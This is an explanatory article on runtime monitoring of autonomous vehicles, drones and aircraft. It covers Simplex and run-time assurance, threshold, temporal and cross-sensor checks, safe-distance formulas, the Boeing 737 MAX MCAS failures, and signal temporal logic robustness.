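# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems with threshold, temporal and cross-sensor checks

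## What does a runtime monitor do, and what kinds of check can it apply?

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system while it operates and checks whether its behaviour meets conditions that engineers specified beforehand. Drones, driverless cars, robots and spacecraft can carry one. Monitors are useful because testing before deployment covers only some of the situations a machine will meet, and because some of its parts, especially neural networks, are hard to verify with the methods engineers normally use to show that software is correct. When a condition fails, the monitor raises an alarm, which, depending on the design, alerts a person, starts a safe manoeuvre or hands control to a simpler controller. Computer scientists call the study of such monitors runtime verification. Aircraft engineers use the term run-time assurance for the monitor together with whatever takes over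 after the alarm.

### From trace to response

A delivery drone descending to land in a garden, for example, has four instruments that help it estimate its height. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to whatever is directly below. A barometer measures air pressure, which falls with altitude. A satellite positioning receiver gives the drone's location in three dimensions. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, which software can use to calculate how far the drone has moved. The flight software merges these readings into one estimate of height and speed, which a controller turns into motor commands.

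A monitor on this drone receives a timestamped copy of the readings, estimates and commands, which form a time-ordered record called the trace. Whenever a new entry arrives, or at fixed intervals, the monitor evaluates its conditions on the trace and gives a verdict on whether each one holds. A failed condition triggers the response. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) gives a minimal example in RTLola, one of several formal languages for writing such conditions. One line declares the altitude readings as an input, and another marks any altitude below zero as a violation and attaches a message to it. The monitor then tests each value as it comes from the altimeter.

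Schwenger also wants data to flow to the monitor without disturbing the system, and the monitor to act on the controller only when it has found a violation. The monitor's output is also useful after the flight, because ordinary logs often leave out sensor data for lack of storage, while the monitor has already picked out the data that matter for safety.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

An alarm helps only if something competent acts on it, and the best-known arrangement for this is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, whose motto for it was "using simplicity to control complexity". It pairs a complex, high-performing controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple, conservative, verified one that serves as the fallback. A decision module passes on the complex controller's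 commands until they would lead into danger, then switches to the fallback's. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Alongside its sophisticated main controller, it runs a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The switch to the fallback has to happen before the system breaks a safety rule, because physical systems have inertia. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint, from the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system within that smaller set indefinitely. If the drone is 1 m above the ground and sinking at 4 m/s, it has broken no rule yet. But if its motors can slow it by at most 4 m/s each second, it needs v²/2a = 16/8 = 2 m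 to stop, so it will hit the ground whichever controller is in charge. A common rule is therefore to shrink the recoverable set by a margin and switch as soon as the state leaves the shrunken set. The margin depends on how fast the state can change and how long the system waits between decisions.

Other designs check predicted states instead. The decision module in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) predicts what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more control interval and the fallback acted from then on. If any predicted state is inadmissible, the module does not let the complex controller act for that interval. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. In their simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions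 even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the fallback or the decision module fails to run correctly in even one control cycle, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

ASTM International, a standards body, turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard uses "complex function" to mean any component that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or an off-the-shelf car part. It surrounds that component with an input manager that validates incoming data, a safety monitor, one or more fallbacks (which it calls recovery functions) and a switch that only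 the monitor controls.

The standard sets two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, marks the edge of acceptable behaviour, and crossing it means that the assurance system has failed. The trigger threshold lies inside it. When the aircraft crosses this threshold, a fallback takes over from the complex function before the aircraft reaches the outer limit. The fallback may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, after which the complex function can resume. It may also have to keep control for the rest of the flight, or it may fail to keep the aircraft within the outer limit.

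The system has coverage only at operating points where both some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. For example, if a drone's only fallback is to land by rangefinder, and the rangefinder works only below 40 m, the drone has no coverage at 80 m, even with a perfect monitor.

The standard's example of a system in service is automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16. The complex function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The monitor leaves the pilot in control until impact with the ground is imminent. It then switches to the fallback, a fixed manoeuvre that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a roll followed by a pull, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft's path is clear of terrain.

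### Inputs, estimates and commands

F3269 does not specify how to build the monitor and allows it to observe the system at several points. On the drone, three points are natural choices, and each would leave different problems undetected.

Monitoring the inputs means testing raw sensor readings before anything uses them. This catches a broken sensor early, but it cannot catch flight software that computes the wrong height from good readings. To catch that, the monitor has to check the software's internal estimates. One suitable rule, from *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, is that the acceleration readings, added up over one second, should match the change in velocity over that second.

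Monitoring the commanded actions catches dangerous commands from the controller, such as a descent at 6 m/s close to the ground. But a bad estimate can make a bad command look reasonable. If the drone's software estimates the height at 20 m when it is really 2 m, a command to descend at 3 m/s passes a check that relies on the same estimate.

A designer can also monitor the aircraft as a whole, ignoring its inner workings. Checking a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone may not cross, requires no knowledge of the controller. Schirmer and colleagues describe a rule that altitude must increase within three seconds of a command to climb. This rule covers the whole path from controller through motors to altimeter, but a violation doesn't show where on that path the fault lies.

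### Threshold, temporal and cross-sensor checks

Whatever data a monitor observes, it applies one of three basic kinds of check or a combination of them. A threshold check compares one value at one moment with a fixed or computed limit. A temporal check tests how values or events are ordered, how long they last or how they change. A cross-sensor check tests whether two or more sources that should describe the same fact agree within their known errors. The rules in the table come from Schwenger and from Schirmer and colleagues.

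| Check | What it needs to know | Typical rule | A fault it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One current value and a limit | Altitude must not be negative | An altimeter that sends corrupted values |
| Temporal | A stretch of the trace, with times | A commanded climb must show within three seconds | A motor that no longer obeys commands |
| Cross-sensor | Two sources for one fact, and the error of each | Sonic altimeter and barometer must agree on altitude within a set margin | A barometer working from the wrong ground pressure |

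Suppose a garbled message from the landing drone's rangefinder gives a height of −3 m (the numbers are illustrative). A threshold check with a lower limit of zero rejects the reading on arrival, without using earlier readings or a second instrument.

Now suppose the rangefinder freezes at 12 m while the drone keeps descending at 1 m/s. Twelve metres is an ordinary height, so the threshold check passes every reading. A temporal check can require the measured height to fall by at least half a metre in every one-second window while the controller commands this descent. The frozen reading breaks this rule just over half a second after the freeze, because the latest window then contains less than half a metre of measured descent.

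The barometer can go wrong in a way that neither check detects. Suppose the air pressure has dropped by about half a hectopascal since take-off, which makes the barometric height roughly 4 m too large. The reading is within range and falls by a metre every second, as expected. A controller that relied on it would still be descending at full speed when the drone reached the ground. But when the barometer gives 10 m, the rangefinder gives 6 m. The difference between a measurement and the value that a model or another sensor predicts for it is called a residual. Here the residual is 4 m, so a monitor with an allowance of 1.5 m raises the alarm. The residual does not show which instrument is at fault. Determining that is called fault identification and requires further information.

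These checks overlap. The frozen rangefinder's readings would also drift away from those of a healthy barometer, and the cross-sensor check would flag the difference after about a second and a half. Schwenger combines the checks in a rule for two velocity sensors, which reports a problem only when they disagree by more than a limit three times in a row. All of these rules compare a number with a limit, but the monitor may compute that number from one reading, a history of readings or a second source.

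### False alarms, missed detections and delay

If the drone drifts over a garden shed 2.5 m high, the rangefinder measures the distance to the roof while the barometer still gives the height above the lawn. The residual exceeds its allowance although both instruments work. This is a false alarm, an alarm raised when nothing is unsafe or faulty. A missed detection is a fault or unsafe action that raises no alarm, or raises one too late to act on. Detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm. For the frozen rangefinder, it was half a second, during which the drone sank half a metre.

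Reducing false alarms can make the monitor miss more errors or respond later. Widening the allowance to 3 m removes the false alarm over the shed, but the monitor then misses every barometer error smaller than 3 m. Waiting for three disagreements in a row prevents a single stray reading from triggering an alarm, but at ten readings a second it adds 0.2 s of delay, or another 20 cm of descent. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much time the fallback needs, so F3269 requires the designer to quantify the delays from sensor input to completed recovery. It also recommends including an acceptable false-alarm rate in the system's specification and preventing rapid switching between the controller and the fallback.

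Developers can check for both kinds of error before deployment. In the procedure Schwenger describes, they take recordings of earlier or simulated runs, mark where an alarm should sound, run the monitor over the recordings and compare its alarms with the marks. A mismatch may come from a badly written rule or from two people understanding the same requirement differently.

### What practitioners report

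There is little evidence on what engineers monitor. For *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked people who build autonomous systems what they monitor. The most common answer was variable values and ranges (29%), followed by requirements (21%) and whether commanded actions achieve their intended results (16%). The most common response to a violation was notifying a human operator (30%), ahead of handing control to the operator (20%) and autonomous action (16%).

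Only 34 people answered, and each could tick several options. The paper presents the figures as shares of respondents, but they are probably shares of all ticks, because 16% of 34 is not a whole number of people and the percentages for responses to a violation add up to almost exactly 100, which is odd if people could tick more than one. If so, the proportion of respondents who monitor ranges is very uncertain. The published figures fit totals of 38 and 62 ticks equally well, and the proportion would be about a third with 38 and just over half with 62.

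The survey is decent evidence that range monitoring was in use in such projects in 2019, but it cannot rank these three methods. With only 34 respondents, a share of 29% would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way even if the sample were random, and that is more than the gap between the most and least common methods. The researchers instead recruited through their own contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to authors, and 40% of those who named an industry worked in space. The survey's categories also don't match the kinds of check, since a "requirement" can be a limit, a rule about time or a comparison of sensors. The survey has little bearing on how engineers monitor learned components now, because the answers date from April to June 2019, when machine learning figured in only 12% of the autonomous components that respondents described.

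## What can a single numeric threshold guarantee, and what does it miss?

Range monitoring, which came first in Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues' survey, is a form of threshold checking. It needs only a current value and a limit, so its quality depends on how well engineers choose the two. If they choose well, they can prove that one car will never run into the back of another, as long as the measurements are right and both cars behave as assumed.

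### Fixed limits and computed limits

A fixed limit is a constant that an engineer writes into the monitor, such as 0 m for the lowest possible altitude. It works when the danger begins at the same value whatever else the machine is doing. But the distance at which a car has to start braking depends on speed and grip, so the monitor has to compute that limit from the car's current state.

Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, and the brakes start to act t seconds after the alarm. The car covers v·t in that time. It then slows at a constant rate a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is

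d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, the car needs 7.5 + 18.75 m, or about 26 m, to stop. On snow it might brake at only 2 m/s². The reaction distance stays the same but the braking distance triples, so the car needs about 64 m.

A monitor with a fixed limit of 26 m therefore works on the dry road and fails on snow, where the car would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). Raising the limit to 64 m makes the car safe on both surfaces, but on dry roads it would then brake about 38 m earlier than it needs to. A computed limit avoids both problems if the car can estimate its grip, but that estimate can be wrong.

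### The safe distance between two moving cars

The formula above assumes that the obstacle stands still, but a car usually follows another moving car, which may brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, extend the calculation to this case. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, and they call their set of rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rule for following another car assumes a bad case on both sides. The front car brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, fairly gently. The smallest safe gap is

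d = max{0, v·ρ + A·ρ²/2 + (v + A·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)}

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the response time. A is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time, b is its minimum braking rate afterwards, and B is the front car's maximum braking rate. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance.

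Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s² (illustrative values). The gap must then be at least 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.3 − 14.1 ≈ 15 m.

The proof that this gap is enough has two parts, the first of which covers a single braking episode. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, so once their speeds are equal, the front car becomes slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars are stationary, and the formula rules out a collision at both points.

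The second part extends this to a whole journey. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by at most A during the response time. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not start moving again while the gap is unsafe. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a collision, and the next one starts from a safe gap. By induction, the rear car never hits the front car.

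*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, to these rules. It states safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. In the head-on case, the cars need a gap equal to the sum of their stopping distances, which is about 58 m with the values above and both cars braking at 6 m/s².

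The guarantee depends on the assumed values being right. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops almost 3 m sooner, and a rear car that kept the minimum gap can hit it. A larger B covers more such cases but requires longer gaps. An infinite B treats every car ahead as stationary, which raises the gap in the example from 15 m to 29 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulation to set the values and note that these can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. If snow limits the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² and the front car's to 3, the gap grows to about 34 m.

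### When a threshold is enough

A threshold check is sufficient if the monitor measures the value to within a known error and the limit leaves the fallback enough room to act. The limit has to allow for both that error and the time between readings.

Suppose the car approaching a stationary obstacle on a dry road has a distance sensor that can be wrong by up to 1 m, and the monitor checks it ten times a second. At 15 m/s the car travels another 1.5 m between checks, so the limit should be 26.25 + 1 + 1.5 m, or about 29 m. With that limit the car stops in time on every approach at 15 m/s, as long as the assumptions about reaction time, braking and sensor error hold. ASTM's aviation standard places the trigger threshold inside the predefined bounds for the same reason.

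The safe-distance proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes that measurements are correct. It addresses what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call nominal safety, which is whether a vehicle makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. They treat failures of that hardware and software separately, as functional safety. To handle sensing errors, they propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object.

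### What a threshold misses

The simplest error that a threshold misses is a wrong value inside the normal range. The landing drone's frozen rangefinder produced such values, and so did its barometer, which had a constant error, or bias. An attacker can also produce them by feeding a sensor a false signal, which is called spoofing. If an obstacle is 20 m away but the sensor reads 40 m, the reading passes a check for a 26 m minimum, and calculating that minimum more carefully would not help.

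A correctly measured value can also be safe in one context and dangerous in another. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) point out in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* that braking at a given moment may prevent a collision on an ordinary road but come too late on snow. They used a hazard analysis method called STPA to list the ways a command can be unsafe in a simulated emergency braking system, including braking when no collision is imminent. No limit on the braking command alone can therefore separate necessary braking from hazardous braking.

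One of their simulated faults shows how this can happen inside the car. When the emergency system brakes, it sends a status signal between 1 and 3 to the speed controller, which should then release the throttle. When the researchers corrupted this signal, the car braked and accelerated at the same time, and the distance to the object ahead fell to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. A limit on that distance would have raised the alarm only once the car was too close. A monitor at the braking controller caught the fault much earlier. Its rule allows a status of zero when the car isn't braking but not when it is decelerating strongly.

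The order or duration of events can also be dangerous. The list of unsafe actions includes braking that starts too late, braking that stops too soon and a status signal that changes before the speed controller has read it. In a second simulation, extra messages from a malicious device on the car's internal network delayed the distance and speed data sent to the braking controller. Data can arrive late even when every value is in range. A monitor that checked the time between successive data packets against a limit detected the attack earlier than one that checked the braking decisions. Both simulations used the same simplified model, so they show that such faults can be dangerous and that monitors can catch them, but not how common the faults are in real cars.

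An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Suppose a drone predicts its next position from its motion and rejects any satellite position more than 1 m from the prediction. If an attacker shifts the satellite position by 0.5 m, the drone accepts it. If the software starts its next prediction from the accepted position, the attacker can add another 0.5 m at the next reading. At ten readings a second, the position error grows by 5 m every second and reaches 50 m after ten seconds, although no reading is more than 0.5 m from its prediction.

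### The cost of noise

Sensor noise makes small errors hard to catch even without an attacker. Suppose a healthy sensor's residual has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) and each reading is independent of the others, the false-alarm rate is easy to calculate.

A two-sided limit at 3σ raises an alarm when the residual is above +3σ or below −3σ. A healthy sensor produces such a residual in 0.27% of readings. At ten readings a second, that is about 97 false alarms an hour. Moving the limit to 5σ cuts this to about one every two days.

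If the sensor develops a bias of 2σ, the residuals centre on 2σ instead of zero. The noise then has to add only 1σ to cross the 3σ limit, which happens in about 16% of readings. To cross the 5σ limit, the noise has to add 3σ, which happens in about 0.1% of readings.

| Limit | False alarms per hour | Chance that one reading reveals a 2σ bias | Average wait for an alarm after the bias begins |
|---|---|---|---|
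| 3σ | 97 | 16% | 0.6 s |
| 4σ | 2.3 | 2.3% | 4.4 s |
| 5σ | 0.02 | 0.1% | 74 s |

The 5σ check eventually catches the bias, because the bias persists and each new reading is another chance to exceed the limit. But a drone descending at 1 m/s would lose an average of 74 m of height before the check caught it. Tests that accumulate evidence over many readings can find a small persistent bias sooner at the same false-alarm rate.

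Real sensors also rarely match these assumptions. Errors in neighbouring readings often have the same sign, so alarms come in clusters. Large errors can be more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. If stray reflections give a rangefinder one wildly wrong reading an hour, those readings alone cause about 50 times as many false alarms as the table shows for the 5σ limit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

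Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8s show what can happen when an automatic function relies on one sensor and a threshold. Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, these engines would have made the control column feel lighter to the pilot than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to correct this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

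A threshold check triggered MCAS, although MCAS was a control function rather than a safety monitor. It activated when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a limit that varied with airspeed. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the wing stalls when it becomes too large. Two vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, measure this angle by turning to line up with the airflow.

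MCAS used only one of the two angle-of-attack vanes. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, each of the two flight control computers read the vane on its own side, and only the master computer for each flight ran MCAS. The left computer was master after power-up, and the role then alternated from flight to flight.

The other vane gave a very different reading on both flights. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, gives the flight recorder values. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left vane read about 20° higher than the right throughout the flight. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left reading rose rapidly to 74.5° shortly after lift-off, 59.2° above the right. Each time, the false reading exceeded the limit and MCAS pushed the nose down.

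MCAS then moved the stabiliser nose-down repeatedly. A single activation could move it by up to 2.5° at 0.27° per second, which takes about nine seconds. If the pilots used their electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back, MCAS stopped and reset, but it started again five seconds later if the measured angle of attack was still too high. Lowering the nose in a real approach to a stall reduces the angle of attack and ends the condition, but the faulty reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did. The NTSB counted more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about six minutes on the Lion Air flight.

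The aircraft's computers could detect an electrical failure in a vane, such as a short circuit, and would then stop marking its data as valid. They could not detect a bent or miscalibrated vane because its signal was electrically normal. The FAA calls such readings "valid erroneous" data. The Lion Air vane was a replacement that a repair company had miscalibrated.

A simple range limit could have rejected the Ethiopian reading, because an airliner in a normal climb does not have an angle of attack of 74.5°. The Lion Air error was harder to catch this way. A bias of about 20° can turn an ordinary angle into one that a real stall could produce, and MCAS was designed to respond to high angles.

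Comparing the two vanes would have revealed both faults. Boeing had specified an alert, AOA DISAGREE, for when the vanes differed by at least 10° for ten seconds. But KNKT found that the delivered software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not, so its pilots never got the alert even though the conditions for it were met. Boeing did not consider the alert a safety feature, and it would not have stopped MCAS, since it only informed the pilots. KNKT thought if the alert had appeared on the previous flight, which had the same fault, the crew would most likely have reported it, and the maintenance procedure for that alert would have uncovered the bias.

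The faulty angle also distorted the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side, and other cross-sensor alerts did warn the crews that the two sides' readings did not match. But those alerts did not identify the vane as the cause, and MCAS did not use them.

The revised software compares the vanes before MCAS can act. If their readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. According to the FAA, Boeing based the 5.5° on the tolerances of the sensors and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The differences on the accident flights, about 20° and 59°, were far above this. With only two vanes, comparing them cannot show which one is wrong, so the software switches MCAS off.

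Boeing also restricted repeated MCAS activations. MCAS can now activate only after the angle of attack rises from below the limit to above it with the flaps up and a pilot flying manually, and only once each time this happens. If repeated activations move the stabiliser too far from its starting position, the software disables MCAS. Boeing did not change the angle at which MCAS activates in normal conditions.

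The single vane only partly explains the accidents. KNKT also describes an incomplete fault report by the previous crew, an unfinished maintenance procedure and poor coordination between the pilots on the accident flight. The previous crew had landed safely with the same fault after switching off the stabiliser motor. Still, the erroneous input started the chain of events in both accidents. The SKYbrary aviation safety entry *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the Ethiopian investigation attributed the loss of control to a false angle from a single source. It adds that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training, and they had neither.

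### The case for thresholds

Despite these limits, threshold checks can be a good choice because a single comparison is fast and takes almost no computing power. The safe-distance rule stays fairly simple in heavy traffic, because the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbouring vehicle and obeys the strictest one.

Thresholds are also easy to verify, which may be their biggest advantage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles to show by test driving alone that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, and that a change to the planning software would mean starting again. A proof about a safe distance does not depend on the planning software, so it still holds after such a change if the car responds as the rule requires. The sensors still need to be tested.

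A better choice of variable can also remove some of the misses. How dangerous a 20 m gap is depends on the closing speed. If the car ahead is only 1 m/s slower, a collision is 20 seconds away at current speeds, but if it is stationary and the following car drives at 15 m/s, the collision is 1.3 seconds away. One of Gautham and colleagues' rules requires the car's speed to be falling whenever this time to collision is shorter than the time the car needs to stop. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so it has to be slowing down by the time it is 37.5 m from a stationary obstacle, about 11 m more than its stopping distance.

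Time to collision also has a weakness, because it does not account for the car ahead braking suddenly. If that car is driving at 14 m/s, the time to collision falls below 2.5 s only when the gap is under 2.5 m. The safe-distance formula, which allows for sudden braking, requires almost 17 m with the same values as before.

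## How are rules about time written and checked while the system runs?

A threshold check uses each reading once and then discards it. A temporal check stores something about the past, such as the previous value, a timer or a count. Even one stored number is enough to catch some faults whose readings stay within every limit. Rules with several conditions and deadlines are easy to misread in English, so researchers write them in formal languages, and software can generate the monitor from the formal rules.

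### Simple timing rules

If a drone can climb or sink at no more than 6 m/s, its height cannot change by more than 0.6 m in a tenth of a second. A rate-of-change rule divides the difference between two readings by the time between them and compares the result with a limit, here 6 m/s. It catches sudden jumps, but it magnifies noise when the readings are close together. If each height reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.14 m. This produces an error of about 1.4 m/s in the calculated speed when the readings are a tenth of a second apart, but only 0.14 m/s when they are a second apart. The longer interval also makes false jumps harder to detect, because a jump of 2 m then adds only 2 m/s to the calculated speed, and the total may stay within the limit.

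A frozen sensor repeats the same value, while noise makes a working sensor's readings vary slightly. Suppose each reading from a working sensor has a 30% chance of equalling the one before. At ten readings a second, the sensor then gives ten identical readings in a row about once every two hours, and twenty in a row about once in 40 years. A monitor that waits for twenty identical readings therefore raises almost no false alarms and takes two seconds to detect a frozen sensor. The rule doesn't work for a sensor that rounds coarsely, because it can give the same reading for minutes while a drone hovers.

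Sensors can also stop sending data. One of Schwenger's rules requires a barometer to deliver between 9 and 11 readings per second. A monitor that runs only when a reading arrives would never detect that the barometer had stopped, so this check needs its own clock.

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row. With Gaussian noise and ten independent readings a second, an alarm on every reading beyond 3σ gives 97 false alarms an hour. Requiring three such readings in a row cuts this to about one in two months, but increases the average time to detect a 2σ bias from 0.6 s to about 30 s. Raising the single-reading limit to 5σ instead would cause more false alarms than the persistence rule and take more than twice as long to detect the same bias.

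Most of this advantage disappears if errors come in clusters. If half of all readings beyond the limit are immediately followed by another, the persistence rule causes about 12 false alarms an hour. The rule can also miss an intermittent fault, because every normal reading resets the count. A sensor that keeps giving two bad readings and then a good one never produces three bad ones in a row. A rule that instead raises an alarm when, for example, five of the last ten readings are bad catches this pattern.

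Separate limits for starting and ending an alarm prevent the rapid switching that ASTM's aviation standard warns about. Suppose a drone switches to its fallback controller when it comes within 5 m of a wall. With a single limit, a measured gap that wavers between 4.9 and 5.1 m could make the drone switch back and forth several times a second. If the alarm ends only when the gap exceeds 7 m, the drone has to move well away from the wall before it switches back. At 6 m the alarm may be on or off, depending on which limit the drone crossed last, so the monitor has to store whether the alarm is on.

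Other rules concern the order and timing of events. A delivery drone may release its parcel only after touching down, and its altitude must increase within three seconds of a climb command. The monitor checks the order by storing whether touchdown has occurred, and checks the deadline by starting a timer when the command arrives. If a second climb command arrives while the timer is running, the English wording of the rule is ambiguous about whether one climb is enough for both commands.

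### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) removes this kind of ambiguity. Temporal logics add operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". According to *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013), STL extends an earlier logic with time bounds by adding numerical conditions. An STL formula can therefore contain a comparison such as "the height is at least 10 m". It has three main temporal operators, each with a time interval [a, b] in seconds, counted from the moment at which the monitor evaluates the formula:

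- always[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment in the interval.
- eventually[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment in the interval.
- φ until[a,b] ψ means that ψ holds at some moment in the interval and that φ holds at every moment before it.

"Eventually" and "always" can both be defined using "until". *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) defines "eventually φ" as "true until φ", and "always φ" as "not φ" never happening.

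The rule about climbing becomes always(climb command → eventually[0,3] climbing), where the arrow means "if … then". Each command starts its own three-second window, and one climb can satisfy two commands if it happens within three seconds after each. The parcel rule becomes (not released) until (landed). Strictly read, this formula also requires the drone to land at some point, which the English sentence does not.

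STL can also express by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. This number is called robustness. Several definitions exist, but *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the one based on minima and maxima as the most common in testing and monitoring. If ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at time t, the definition is:

- ρ(x ≥ c, t) = x(t) − c
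- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(always[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(eventually[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times
- ρ(φ until[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over the same times t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to t′)

The minimum is used where every part has to hold, because the weakest part then decides the result, and the maximum is used where one part is enough. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains the temporal operators in the same way, with "always" as an "and" over all moments in time and "eventually" as an "or" over them.

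The trace satisfies the formula if the robustness is positive and violates it if the robustness is negative. If the robustness is exactly zero, the trace may do either. The size of the robustness shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. For example, if the robustness is 0.2, the verdict is correct as long as every comparison in the formula is off by less than 0.2.

### A landing rule

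Suppose the landing drone has to slow down near the ground. Whenever its height is below 10 m, its descent speed must fall below 1 m/s within two seconds. In STL, with height h and descent speed v, this is

always(h < 10 → eventually[0,2] v < 1)

The monitor receives one sample per second. At t = 2 s the height is 9 m, and the descent speeds at t = 2, 3 and 4 s are 1.8, 1.4 and 0.8 m/s. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of the values for "not A" and for B. The height is 1 m below the limit, so "not below 10 m" has robustness −1. The speed margins are 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The obligation that begins at t = 2 s therefore has robustness

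max(−1, max(−0.8, −0.4, 0.2)) = 0.2

The drone meets the rule with 0.2 m/s to spare. If the last speed is 1.1 m/s instead, the last margin is −0.1 and the result is max(−1, −0.1) = −0.1, so the drone has violated the rule by 0.1 m/s. A threshold check with a limit of 3 m/s would raise no alarm in either case, because no speed exceeds 1.8 m/s.

This covers only the obligation that begins at t = 2 s. The "always" operator creates a new obligation at every sample below 10 m, and the robustness of the whole rule is the lowest of the obligations' robustness values.

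The calculation also compares metres with metres per second, so the size of the result depends on the choice of units. If the engineer enters the height in kilometres, the height term in the second case changes from −1 to −0.001. The result is then −0.001, which has the correct sign but makes a clear violation look marginal. Dividing each margin by its sensor's typical error solves this. With errors of 0.5 m for height and 0.1 m/s for speed, the terms become −2 and −1, and the robustness is −1. The violation is as large as one typical speed error, so noise could have caused it.

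Because the rule uses "eventually", a single sample below 1 m/s satisfies it. A drone that slows to 0.8 m/s for an instant and then speeds up again meets the obligation from t = 2 s. The stricter formula eventually[0,2] always[0,1] v < 1 requires the drone to slow to below 1 m/s within two seconds and stay below it for another second.

### Undecided verdicts and rules about the past

At t = 2 s the monitor cannot yet judge the landing rule, because the drone is too fast but still has two seconds to slow down. The result is still undecided at t = 3 s, so the monitor reports a missed deadline only at t = 4 s. It can sometimes confirm success earlier, as it could here if the speed had dropped to 0.8 m/s at t = 3 s. For an "always" rule, one bad sample proves a violation at once, but the monitor can confirm success only at the end of the interval.

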